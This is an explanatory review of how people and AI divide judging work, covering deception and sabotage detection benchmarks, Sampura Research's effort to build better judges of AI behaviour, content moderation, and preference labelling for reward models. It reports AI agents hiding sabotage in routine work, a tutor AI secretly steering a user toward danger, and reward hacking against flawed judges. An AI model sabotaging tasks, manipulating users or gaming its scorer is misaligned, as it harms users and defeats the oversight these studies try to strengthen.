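The researchers also read the items on which people and the AI disagreed, looking for features that might work better than confidence. In FACTS Search, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single lookup, while those that only the AI got right required chaining several facts. In Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation and the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. In SHADE-Arena, people recognized patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage buried in routine work, which a judge can find only by checking each action against the instructions.

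A system could count the lookups a question needs before anyone answers it. But sending all the single-lookup questions to people would help only if people beat the AI on those questions overall, and the researchers can't tell whether they do because they read only the disagreements.

The type of threat is harder to use for routing because, as with cirrhosis on CT scans, it is what the judge is supposed to find out. A system could instead have a person check every conversation for manipulation while the AI checks for technical threats, but then people would have to read everything. The pattern also needs testing on new conversations, because there were only 13 disagreements among the 60 test items in Hidden Agenda.

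Xu and colleagues consider deception detection particularly promising because it supplied 28 of the 85 items that only people got right. But these were yes/no questions, where lucky guesses inflate the ceiling. The AI made 49 errors on the three deception datasets. Random guessing would have gotten 24 or 25 of those right on average, and people got 28 right. In SHADE-Arena, which seemed to offer the most room for improvement, people were right on 14 of the AI's 27 errors, almost exactly the number expected by chance.

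About two-thirds of the SHADE-Arena transcripts were deceptive, so someone who called every one suspicious would have outscored both people and the AI. The labels may partly explain these low scores. The researchers labeled a transcript innocent if the agent completed its ordinary task but not its hidden one. If some of those agents tried sabotage and failed, a reader who noticed the attempt would have been marked wrong.

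### Showing people two candidate answers

Xu and colleagues next tested whether AI assistance could help people with the questions the AI was least sure about. They took the bottom tenth of each dataset by AI confidence, or the bottom fifth for BIG-Bench, which gave 122 test questions. New participants saw the AI's two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of both.

Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%, which put people one question ahead of the AI.

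| | Individuals unaided | Individuals shown two answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

About two-thirds of the individual gain came from questions the AI had already got right. On the questions the AI got wrong, where people could have added value, the 5-point increase could be due to chance.

The researchers call this over-reliance, and people did adopt one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time when the AI was wrong. On average, though, they did no worse on those questions than people without help. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict lost about 16 points when the AI was wrong. Offering a second suggestion may limit the damage, because it is sometimes right when the first is not. But on some of the puzzles and science questions where people failed to benefit, the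 second suggestion was right and they seemed to fix on the first.

Suggestions helped most when they were quick to check, for example when they pointed readers to the relevant part of a long story. They could do harm when checking was tedious. On 15 questions, the majority was right unaided but wrong after seeing two incorrect suggestions. Eight of those questions came from FACTS Search.

### Splitting questions into parts

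In the second form of assistance, subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts on average, answered each one and stated its confidence. A person had to answer the parts on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of them, and the AI combined all the answers into a final one.

This worked best on FACTS Search, where the majority got 11 of 20 questions right, compared with 9 for unaided people and 6 for the AI. Each step in a chain of facts is a separate lookup, so a person can supply the one the AI is missing. On the long stories, accuracy rose from 6 of 16 to 10 of 16, but this is weak evidence about human judgment because the AI had answered nearly every part itself and also got 10 of 16 alone.

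On graduate-level science, by contrast, the number of right answers fell from 6 out of 12 to 1. Many of those problems require a solver to satisfy several constraints at once. On some of them, the AI was confident about every part, sent none to a person, and still reached the wrong answer.

On the deception items, delegation got none of 17 right, while the AI alone got 14. The AI had broken down the topic of each conversation instead of the question people had to answer about it. For one conversation, in which a tutor was secretly steering a user toward an unsafe action, it wrote ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the AI to write questions that assess behavior, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

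Across the full test set, routing with either form of assistance did no better than routing to unaided people.

### Reasons for caution

The four extra right answers may have been luck. The researchers put the study's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, at 5.4% for the gain they observed. A standard significance test gives a false positive about 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the study could barely distinguish a real gain of that size from no gain. The researchers had planned for at least 1,500 items, enough to detect a gain like the one in fact-checking, but they ended up with 952 test items and a gain a quarter as large.

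On the 122 hard questions, routing significantly beat the AI in an analysis of individual answers, but that analysis counts each question three times. The majority-vote version showed no significant difference.

The human evaluation could have been stronger. The participants were not experts, which matters most for the science and exam questions. They spent an average of about three minutes per item, which is very little for a long story or the record of an agent's work. They could also use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Some of their answers may therefore have repeated an AI's mistakes, which would shrink the complementarity region.

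The datasets were public, so GPT-5-mini may have seen some of the answers in training. Newer models have since outperformed it. A stronger model would probably leave people fewer errors to correct, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the economists' fact-checking calculations, but its confidence might also be more informative.

### Sampura Research

Rishub Jain responded to the small gains with *Human-AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm*, a funding request for a follow-up project. It proposed larger models, better confidence estimates and harder conversations, on which unaided people and AI both score below 70%. The original study cost about $18,000, nine-tenths of it for human ratings.

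In 2026 Jain and a co-founder launched Sampura Research, a nonprofit with about $11 million in grants and pledges from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) presents it as pushback against AI companies' growing use of AI to oversee AI.

Sampura Research's first goal, according to its job advertisement *Founding Member of Technical Staff*, is to build better judges, meaning people, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess an AI's behavior. Sampura wants better judges because a poor one used in training can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how it is scored, and a poor one used in evaluation can miss misaligned behavior. It plans a leaderboard that compares human, AI and hybrid judges.

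Sampura argues in its announcement that trusted humans add a layer of defense uncorrelated with the AI's. The counts from the eight datasets imply a correlation of about 0.28 between human and AI errors, so the claim did not strictly hold for those raters and that model. On the deception items the correlation was only about 0.11, closer to what Sampura hopes for. Human checks might also be worth more when an AI judge shares blind spots with the model it is judging, but the study didn't test that.

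In response to the announcement, one reader said that building a leaderboard able to expose the weaknesses of leading AI systems would take a great deal of human labor. Some of the planned topics, such as cultural bias and emotional dependence on AI companions, also involve values on which reasonable people disagree, so there is no agreed ground truth for measuring how much accuracy a human adds.

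The same reader asked how Sampura would avoid a flawed metric if it kept improving judges against a fixed leaderboard, since that could reproduce the reward hacking it wants to prevent. Another worry was that better judges would help companies build more capable models as well as safer ones. Sampura wants its work to favor safety but also wants its methods to carry over to tasks that measure capability.

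Jain and Joshua Jacob, a fellow Google alumnus who planned to join Sampura, told Bloomberg they accept that AI alone may turn out to be the best judge of AI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research center, questioned general benchmarks and called for tests tailored to particular uses, much as regulators approve a drug for a specific illness and dose. The nine-dataset study gives her objection some support, because three of its four extra right answers came from one dataset and the kinds of question people did better on differed between datasets. A single overall score could therefore easily hide a niche.

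## Human and AI moderators of online content

Social media companies divide cases between AI and people on a far larger scale than hospitals do. Software scores new posts by how likely they are to break the platform's rules. It removes those with the highest scores, leaves most others up, and sends some to a queue for human reviewers, who also handle posts that users report. A user who disagrees with the result can appeal to the platform and then, in the European Union, to an independent body. AI can also shorten the queue. According to TechRound's summary of an early 2025 report by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, Meta's language models took out posts they rated as very likely harmless. In breast screening, AI cleared low-risk mammograms in much the same way.

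Most human reviewers have little room for judgment. *CoPE* (2025), a paper about a small language model that applies content policies, explains that frontline reviewers follow detailed written rules designed to minimize individual discretion. Policy specialists can take a broader view of what the platform wants, but they work too slowly to review more than a tiny fraction of cases. Comparing AI with frontline reviewers therefore tests how faithfully each applies written rules, and gives little evidence about how AI compares with specialists.

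### Reviewers and models on the same videos

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) compared professional reviewers with six AI models on brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from videos the advertiser considers unsuitable. The researchers work at Zefr, a brand-safety company. They used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, 500 for each of three categories. The videos were in a dozen languages, about a third of them in English. The models received the policy as a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a single yes was enough to flag the video.

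Precision is the share of flagged videos that belong in the category, and recall is another name for sensitivity. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

| | Precision | Recall | F1: drugs, alcohol, tobacco | F1: death, injury, war | F1: children's content | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
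| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.93 | $419 |

The reviewers had the highest F1 in every category. GPT-4o did worst on death, injury and war, where it missed more than a third of the relevant videos.

Overall, the reviewers outperformed Gemini 2.0 Flash because they raised fewer false alarms. Based on the published rates, Gemini missed about 19 of the 823 risky videos and the reviewers missed about 25. But Gemini wrongly flagged about 154 of the 677 safe videos, and the reviewers only about 13. The cases where reviewers can help are easy to identify in advance, because they are among the videos Gemini flags. If reviewers checked only those, they would watch about 960 of the 1,500 videos. At the same error rates, and if the flags didn't sway the reviewers,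 Gemini and the reviewers together would classify at least 96% of the videos correctly, compared with about 88% for Gemini alone and 97% for the reviewers alone.

The comparison favors the reviewers, though. A senior colleague scored them by checking a sample of their decisions, while the models were scored mostly against those same decisions. For one video about the fictional serial killer Dexter, all six models were right and the reviewer was wrong, and the senior colleague corrected the label. A similar mistake in a video that nobody rechecked would have counted against the models. The yes/no questions may also have lowered the models' precision, since each extra question is another chance for a wrong yes. The models all date from early 2025 or before.

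### Why people check what the AI wants to remove

More than half of the Zefr videos were risky, but violations are rare on a real platform, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem. Suppose 0.29% of posts are hateful, and an AI catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 posts, it would flag 232 hateful ones and 997 others. If the platform removed them all, about four out of five removals would be mistakes.

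The 0.29% is an estimate from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from one day in September 2022, using Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, with three people labeling each tweet. No AI system tested could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many that were not hateful. This was true even of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released long after the tweets appeared.

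But specialized classifiers were good at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful ones were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. By these figures, a reviewer who read only that top group would find one hateful tweet in about every 22, compared with one in 345 at random. Many of the top-scoring false alarms used crude or aggressive language without attacking a protected group, or quoted hate to discuss it.

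Tonneau and colleagues then simulated reviewers who start with the tweets most likely to be hateful and widely seen. With the number of moderators that the platform reported, this would have prevented an average of only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate across six languages. It took about 1,000 moderators to review German tweets effectively and at least ten times as many for Arabic, partly because the AI ranked Arabic tweets less well. At the reported staffing, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were practically unmoderated. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

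The study shows where reviewers' time would go furthest, but it can't compare people with AI, because human labels were the ground truth.

### Which human strengths researchers have measured

Defenders of human moderation usually mention satire, reclaimed slurs, dialect, less common languages, local politics and new code words. The evidence is best for reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared models' classifications with human labels on tweets containing slurs. WildGuard, a model built for safety checks, did not correctly identify any reclaimed uses and had an accuracy of 37%. Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, classified nearly everything as hate, whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory.

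Some of the models identified reclaimed uses of slurs fairly well, but the moderation systems still tended to treat those uses as hateful or toxic. If a model can recognize a reclaimed slur, a platform may be able to fix the problem by changing how the model then handles the post, without sending it to a person. If the model can't, the platform could simply use the presence of the slur to decide which posts a person should review. The study didn't score a separate group of moderators against the labels, so its results can't be used to estimate how much that routing would improve accuracy.

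Two studies found that AI moderation works worse in some languages than in others. Neither measured how the accuracy of human reviewers varies between languages, and people may do worse in some of them too. Tonneau and colleagues found that detection was particularly poor in non-European languages. It was also worse in English than in several other European languages, even though developers have far more English data to train on. Levi and colleagues write that their models did worse on videos that weren't in English, but they give no figures by language. Their example is a Japanese video about caffeine addiction, which all six models put in the drugs category.

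Two sources disagree about whether AI can keep up with new code words, and neither gives results for terms that appeared after a model's training. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a language model can rely only on the past language it learned from, while the meaning of a post depends on current context. Meta (2026) says its newer systems can adapt to changing slang, code words and emoji meanings. It plans to give AI more of the work in areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. One way to test these claims would be to have moderators and a model judge the same posts soon after a term appears, and again some months later.

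Satire is in a similar position. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta says that language models understand satire better than older classifiers did, but this doesn't compare the models with people. Levi and colleagues did not test dialect or local politics, and the case for human moderators in those areas rests mostly on what moderators and other staff report from experience.

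### Rules for when the AI may act

If people know where a model is reliable, they could write that knowledge down. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this with social media comments in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). They had previously run a model on a Reddit community, but the moderators asked them to switch it off because it flagged too many harmless comments.

In conditional delegation, a person decides before deployment which kinds of cases the model may handle:

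1. The person searches existing comments for a keyword and looks at how the model judges them.
2. If its judgments look reliable, the person adds the keyword to a list.
3. Once deployed, the system flags a comment only if it contains a listed keyword and the model also predicts that it is toxic.

An ordinary keyword filter with "trash" on its list would flag a comment about taking out the trash. A model working alone might flag a friendly comment full of swearing. With the same list, the combined system could flag an insult that uses "trash" without flagging either of those comments.

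In the experiment, 240 crowdworkers wrote such rules, some with a model trained on comments from the same community and others with one trained on different data. Adding the rules raised precision compared with using either model alone. Combining the rules with the first model also beat ordinary keyword filtering. The second model was so much weaker that keyword filters did better than its combination with the rules. Showing people which words had influenced the model's predictions helped them find good rules faster.

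Anyone can read a list of keywords and object to an entry, which is much harder with a threshold on an AI's score. The list marks where the AI can be trusted, but it doesn't show that people would do better on everything else, and Lai and colleagues didn't test that. They also gave little weight to recall, because volunteer moderators rarely have time to find every toxic comment, so little can be learned from their results about harmful comments that contain no listed word.

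A later approach, which *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* calls policy-as-prompt, gives the written rules directly to a language model. This is more flexible than a keyword list, but unlike conditional delegation, it doesn't require anyone to work out where the model will misread the rules, which is the step that matters for finding a niche.

### When trained people disagree about a rule

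A moderation label is supposed to apply a shared rule rather than express a personal preference, but trained people still disagree about what a rule covers. For example, Tonneau and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as hate.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of trained reviewers would call a certain kind of post a violation, and that the ground truth is the majority vote of three of them. The majority will say "violation" about 65% of the time, so an AI that always labels such posts violations will score about 65%. That is the best anyone could do if nothing else about a post predicts the vote. Another reviewer with the same training will score about 53%, but on 14% of the posts that reviewer will match the ground truth and the AI won't. Those posts would count toward the complementarity region even though the reviewer has no information that the AI lacks. Sending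 this kind of post to reviewers instead of the AI would lower the score, and only someone with authority over the policy could settle what the rule means.

Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist language, meaning language that treats disabled people as lesser, in short stories about characters with disabilities similar to their own. The participants often disagreed, even though their experience might be expected to give them a clear advantage in this task. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, ranged from 0.18 for stories about reduced mobility to 0.40 for stories about intellectual or learning disabilities.

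The researchers then combined these responses into one human annotation of each story and had GPT-4o annotate the same stories. About 106 other disabled people rated both versions, believing that AI had written them. They agreed with each annotation about 72% of the time. The human version scored slightly higher for identifying ableist phrases in six of the seven groups, and the AI's corrections scored slightly higher in six of the seven, but neither overall difference was statistically significant. Of the raters, 43.9% preferred the AI annotator and 23.4% preferred the human version.

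This is evidence against assuming that people from the affected group will always judge such language better than an AI. However, it measures whether readers accept an annotation, and they may accept one that has missed something. The human version also combined several people's annotations, including any phrase that at least two of them had marked for similar reasons. GPT-4o drafted its explanations and corrections, and the researchers edited them to stay close to the participants' words. The result therefore can't show how a single trained moderator would compare.

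The choice of reference labels can also make a platform look better or worse. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers labeled posts from the social network Bluesky according to its own policy. They judged that 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated were unsafe. The other 16.3% may be Bluesky's mistakes, or the two researchers may have read the policy differently from its moderators. Meta had a similar problem with its own reviewers. The measured share of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work, which affected how they labeled the samples.

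### How Meta divided the work

The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta now uses language models for roughly half of the reviews it used to request from humans, and plans to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta's policy resembles conditional delegation but is much coarser. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only after it has consistently done better than current methods.

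People still write the policies, make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account, and handle reports to law enforcement. Meta describes these as its highest-impact decisions. Their impact is a reason to involve a person, but it isn't evidence that people make these decisions more accurately than AI.

Meta publishes a few comparisons by type of violation. Its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Some of this advantage may come from volume, since software can examine far more posts than people can. The figures don't show how the AI and the review teams would compare on the same posts.

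Meta says that, overall, its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. But Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and takes down posts it shouldn't (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be true if the AI does worse in particular languages. Outsiders can't check this because Meta gives neither a sample size nor a breakdown by language for the 13% figure. Meta says the systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how accurately they moderate posts in each language.

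According to the European Commission, large platforms in the EU must describe their moderators' qualifications and language skills in their transparency reports. Tonneau and colleagues took their staffing figures from one of these reports. Such figures can show where human reviewers are scarce, but not where they are most needed.

### What appeals reveal about errors

Appeals seem to provide an existing record of moderation mistakes. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that EU users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures in two years, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes between users and platforms, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. The centre overturned 70% of the 1,400 decisions in which a platform had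 left up content reported as hate speech, according to Euronews (2026).

These rates are probably far higher than the platforms' overall error rates, because people mostly contest decisions they think are wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so 8% to 9% of the content that Meta acted on had not broken its rules. Meta estimates precision from samples of that content, whether or not anyone appealed. It also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in one quarter of 2025. This figure is much lower because it is a share of all posts, nearly all of which Meta left alone. With hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

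A reversal rate can also point to the wrong group of users. In this invented example, every appeal gets the right answer:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 100 | 200 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 50 | 20 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 45 | 80 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 53% | 20% |

The platform makes twice as many mistakes in language B as in language A, but its reversal rate in B is less than half as high. Speakers of A contest half of the wrong removals and only 5% of the correct ones, while speakers of B contest 10% of both. Perhaps the platform hasn't translated its rules into B, so its speakers can't tell which removals were mistakes. A company that assigned reviewers by reversal rate would send them to A.

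Harmful posts that stay up are even less visible, because nobody can contest a decision until someone has noticed and reported the post. Random sampling can find them. On Bluesky, where both AI and people moderate, the two researchers judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts to be unsafe.

An appeal can still help decide whether to send a particular case to a human. It arrives before anyone has rechecked the decision, and contested decisions are probably wrong more often than others. The user may also explain a joke or a local reference that the first reviewer missed. But the published reversal rates don't separate AI decisions from human ones, so they can't show whose mistakes the appeals corrected. They also don't show whether a second AI review would have done as well as a human one.

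The bias can also affect AI moderators. Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Those decisions cover only contested mistakes, so they give the models fewer examples of mistakes affecting people who rarely appeal.

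## Which preference labels to collect from people

Moderators apply a company's rules, and even trained ones disagree about what a rule covers. Chatbot developers also need judgments that no rule settles, such as which of two replies is clearer or kinder. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, developers use preferences when there is no right answer.

### How comparisons train a reward model

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers use preferences as a proxy, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A labeler reads a prompt and two AI answers and picks the better one. Thousands of such labels train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual method assumes that the gap between two scores determines how likely a labeler is to prefer one answer:

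**chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the preference labels as well as possible. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

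The labeler can be another AI. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) gives the high cost of human labels as the main reason for using AI labels. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that AI-generated training data only worked well once models about as good as GPT-4 existed. In the first well-known system of this kind, from 2022, an AI judged which answers were less harmful, and people judged which were more helpful.

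Human labels now often make up a small share of all preference labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people fully checked fewer than 500,000 comparisons, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each, while automatic methods curated tens of millions more. The paper credits the human contribution with most of the gains. Its main evidence is that training on 290,000 carefully curated comparisons was enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which was much larger. This shows the value of careful selection, but it doesn't separate the effect of the human labels from that of the curation.

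### Valuing a label by its effect on training

A preference label affects every answer that the reward model later scores, whereas a radiologist who replaces an AI's verdict on a scan changes only that patient's result. Random labeling mistakes partly cancel out, but a consistent mistake teaches the model a false rule. If an AI labeler always favors the longer answer, for example, the reward model will learn to reward length, and more labels from the same AI won't fix it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this bias as any difference between the AI's probability of preferring an answer and people's.

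Hybrid preference routing, or HyPER, which Miranda, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore asks which human labels would most improve the trained model. It has four steps:

1. Collect a human label and an AI label for the same set of comparisons.
2. Build many training sets from them, each with human labels on a different selection of comparisons and AI labels on the rest. Train a reward model on each set and test it.
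3. Fit a second model that predicts the test result from features of the comparisons that got human labels.
4. Use those predictions to choose the best mixture.

In an invented example, a reward model trained only on AI labels scores 70% on a test. Replacing 200 of those labels with human ones raises the score to 71% if the comparisons are about medicine and to 74% if they are about jokes. A second model trained on these results would learn that human labels raise the score more on jokes, even if the AI labeler was equally unsure about both subjects or more confident about the jokes.

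A confidence threshold, like the one in the fact-checking experiments, would miss this difference because it estimates how likely the AI is to be wrong about a case, whereas HyPER estimates how much a set of human labels would improve the reward model. Human labels on cases the AI often gets wrong may still do little to improve the reward model if people answer inconsistently or the model has already learned the relevant pattern from other comparisons.

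HyPER takes a lot of work up front, because someone has to collect both human and AI labels and train many reward models before it saves any human effort. The result also depends on the test. If the test rewards the same things that the AI labeler prefers, HyPER will assign few of the labels to people.

### Choosing whose preferences to ask about

A reward model can do well on average and still serve some people badly, because an AI labeler predicts some people's preferences better than others'. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) presents a way to choose human labels that accounts for this difference. As in HyPER, people label some comparisons and an AI labels the rest.

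The AI labeler reads a profile of a person and estimates the probability *p* that this person would prefer the first of two answers. Several other models make the same estimate, and their average is *μ*. If *μ* is right, the labeler's expected squared error is

**μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²**

Three invented comparisons show how this differs from low confidence:

| | AI labeler (*p*) | Other models (*μ*) | Expected error |
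|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Labeler is confident, others agree | 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Labeler is confident, others disagree | 90% | 40% | 0.49 |

A confidence rule would ask a person about the first comparison. This method asks about the third.

The method then multiplies the expected error by two weights. One is a fixed priority for any group the developer wants to favor. The other is (utility + 0.5)^(ρ − 1), where utility measures how well the labels already represent the person (1 minus their average error). A lower ρ gives more weight to people the AI represents badly. At ρ = −5, a label for someone with a utility of 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as an equally informative label for someone at 0.85. The method updates the person's utility after each choice, so nobody stays the top priority indefinitely.

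Ding and colleagues tested the method with a budget that covered 20% of comparisons. They trained chatbots directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, and measured how well each one predicted people's preferences on new comparisons. The method achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement that would have come from replacing every AI label with the true one. Choosing the labels by the AI's uncertainty instead, with the same group priorities, achieved 40% to 49%.

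The total improvement available was small, however. The method beat a strong earlier one, BAL-PM, by 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale. The fairness settings also mattered less than the search for AI errors. Doubling the priority of a chosen tenth of the people, with ρ at 1, raised the quality of their labels by 9 to 10 points and lowered it for others. But in the two datasets where the researchers varied the settings and trained chatbots on the results, the average for each tracked group changed by at most 0.13 points among people whose comparisons were in the training data.

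These "human" labels were synthetic preferences generated for role-played people. The experiment shows that the method can find where a small model mispredicts such preferences, but not how much real people would add. The models that helped choose the comparisons were also much larger than the AI labeler, so a developer might have closed part of the gap by using those models' labels instead of asking people.

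### Paying for scores or comparisons

People can also give different kinds of label at different prices. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider two AI models that each estimate something, such as how polite a message is. A person can provide the correct score, which is expensive, or just say which AI estimate is closer, which is cheap. The AI estimates themselves are free. If a correct score costs *c* times as much as a comparison, the budget constraint is

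**c × number of scores + number of comparisons ≤ budget**

Dong and colleagues prove that some correct scores are necessary whenever they contain information that the comparisons lack. Comparisons are worth adding when a score's extra information doesn't justify its extra cost. For example, if a score is three times as informative as a comparison but costs ten times as much, the best plan includes comparisons.

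The researchers tested this on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, and got more precise estimates of how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe" than with scores alone. They derived the comparisons from the existing ratings instead of asking people to make them. The aim was also to estimate a statistic, and a plan that does this well may not be best for training a reward model.

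### What AI labels can miss

If AI labelers consistently value different things than users do, their labels will train chatbots toward the wrong goal. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference in 1.17 million answers from Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site), Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes, divided them into four levels, and asked AI models to write answers aimed at each level.

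When aiming higher, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among the real answers, the more popular ones tended to have more emotional appeal and memorable expression, and very slightly less explicit reasoning. A rule learned from the AI-written answers correctly predicted which real answers were popular 24% to 26% of the time, about as often as chance (25%).

This is indirect evidence about labels, because a model that writes stiff answers might still recognize a popular one. Zhang and colleagues report that AI judges tracked real engagement less well than a simple predictor based on an answer's logic, emotion and expression. But votes also depend on who sees an answer and when, and most voters didn't ask the question.

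*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer. AI models revised the answer with and without seeing the objection. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the objection and 70% without it. An AI judge then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one informed by the objection had fixed the problem. It chose the fixed one in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for a smaller one.

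Those two figures are shaky because the judge could also declare a tie, and because another AI had decided which revisions fixed the problem, with only weak agreement from a human checker (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much better (a kappa of 0.81) in a second experiment with planted errors and simulated complaints. There the judge chose the fixed answer 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. An AI judge can therefore miss faults that a user would point out. User complaints might be an easy way to spot comparisons that need a human label, though the study didn't test this.

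Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. An AI filter put about half of the complaints in this category. The user knows these wishes, but an evaluator could not discover them by being better at judging responses.

### Whether people are always right about their own preferences

A biopsy settles whether a scan showed cancer, and an AI can agree with biopsies more often than a radiologist does. But if the question is which of two replies a user prefers, one view is that the user's own answer is the ground truth. Human accuracy in the gain rule is then 100%, so an AI can match the user but never do better, and this niche will remain however capable AI becomes.

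The benefit of asking users what they prefer could still shrink to almost nothing. If an AI predicted a user's choices 98% of the time, asking could improve accuracy by only 2 points, which may not be worth the interruption. Current evidence suggests that models are far from that level. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people held 200 conversations with chatbots on personal and everyday topics. After each reply, the participants saw an alternative, wrote their own ideal version and compared the three. The best of 11 AI models predicted their choices 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and five of the models tended to rank the replies in the opposite order to the participants. People may favor their own writing, though, so choices between two AI replies could be easier to predict. The models did better on yes/no questions about how the participant wanted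 the chatbot to behave, answering 77% to 83% correctly.

The argument also applies only to labels from the user, while most human labels come from hired raters. Shi and colleagues tested the difference using comparisons drawn from the same conversations. On 412 of them, the majority view of three hired raters matched the original user's choice 46.1% of the time. Two AI models, Gemini and Sonnet, matched it 48.8% and 53.4% of the time. When the raters and Sonnet agreed, they matched the user in 120 cases and differed in 122, so even their agreement did not predict the user's choice. The raters and models were not shown earlier parts of the conversation that the user had seen, which probably made the task harder for all of them.

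Hired raters may be useful for comparing nearly identical replies. When they and Sonnet disagreed on such pairs, the raters were right 42 times and Sonnet 25 times. When they disagreed on other pairs, Sonnet was right 75 times and the raters 28 times. In one case, two replies about music and hormones made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The user and all three raters preferred that reply, while both AI models chose the other, which had a generic introduction and conclusion.

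A program can measure how similar two replies are before anyone judges them, so this rule would be easy to apply. Sending the near-identical pairs to human raters would have raised Sonnet's 53.4% to about 57.5%. But the researchers found the pattern by looking through the results, and chance would produce a split as uneven as 42 to 25 about one time in 20. With Gemini the split was 38 to 25.

Developers can't assume that hired raters agree with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most major papers on training with human feedback don't report how often their raters agreed.

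A third difficulty is that one person can express conflicting preferences. Someone may click on a provocative answer, vote for a funny one, and say on reflection that a careful one was better. Zhang and colleagues' results may reflect such a conflict. They edited AI-written answers to remove excess explanation, and people preferred the edited answers to real ones from the three sites 67.4% of the time, although the real answers seemed human more often. The voters and the judges were different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone contradicted themselves. But a developer who trains on votes may get a different chatbot from one who trains on considered comparisons, and even if people are right about their own preferences, developers still have to decide which to use.

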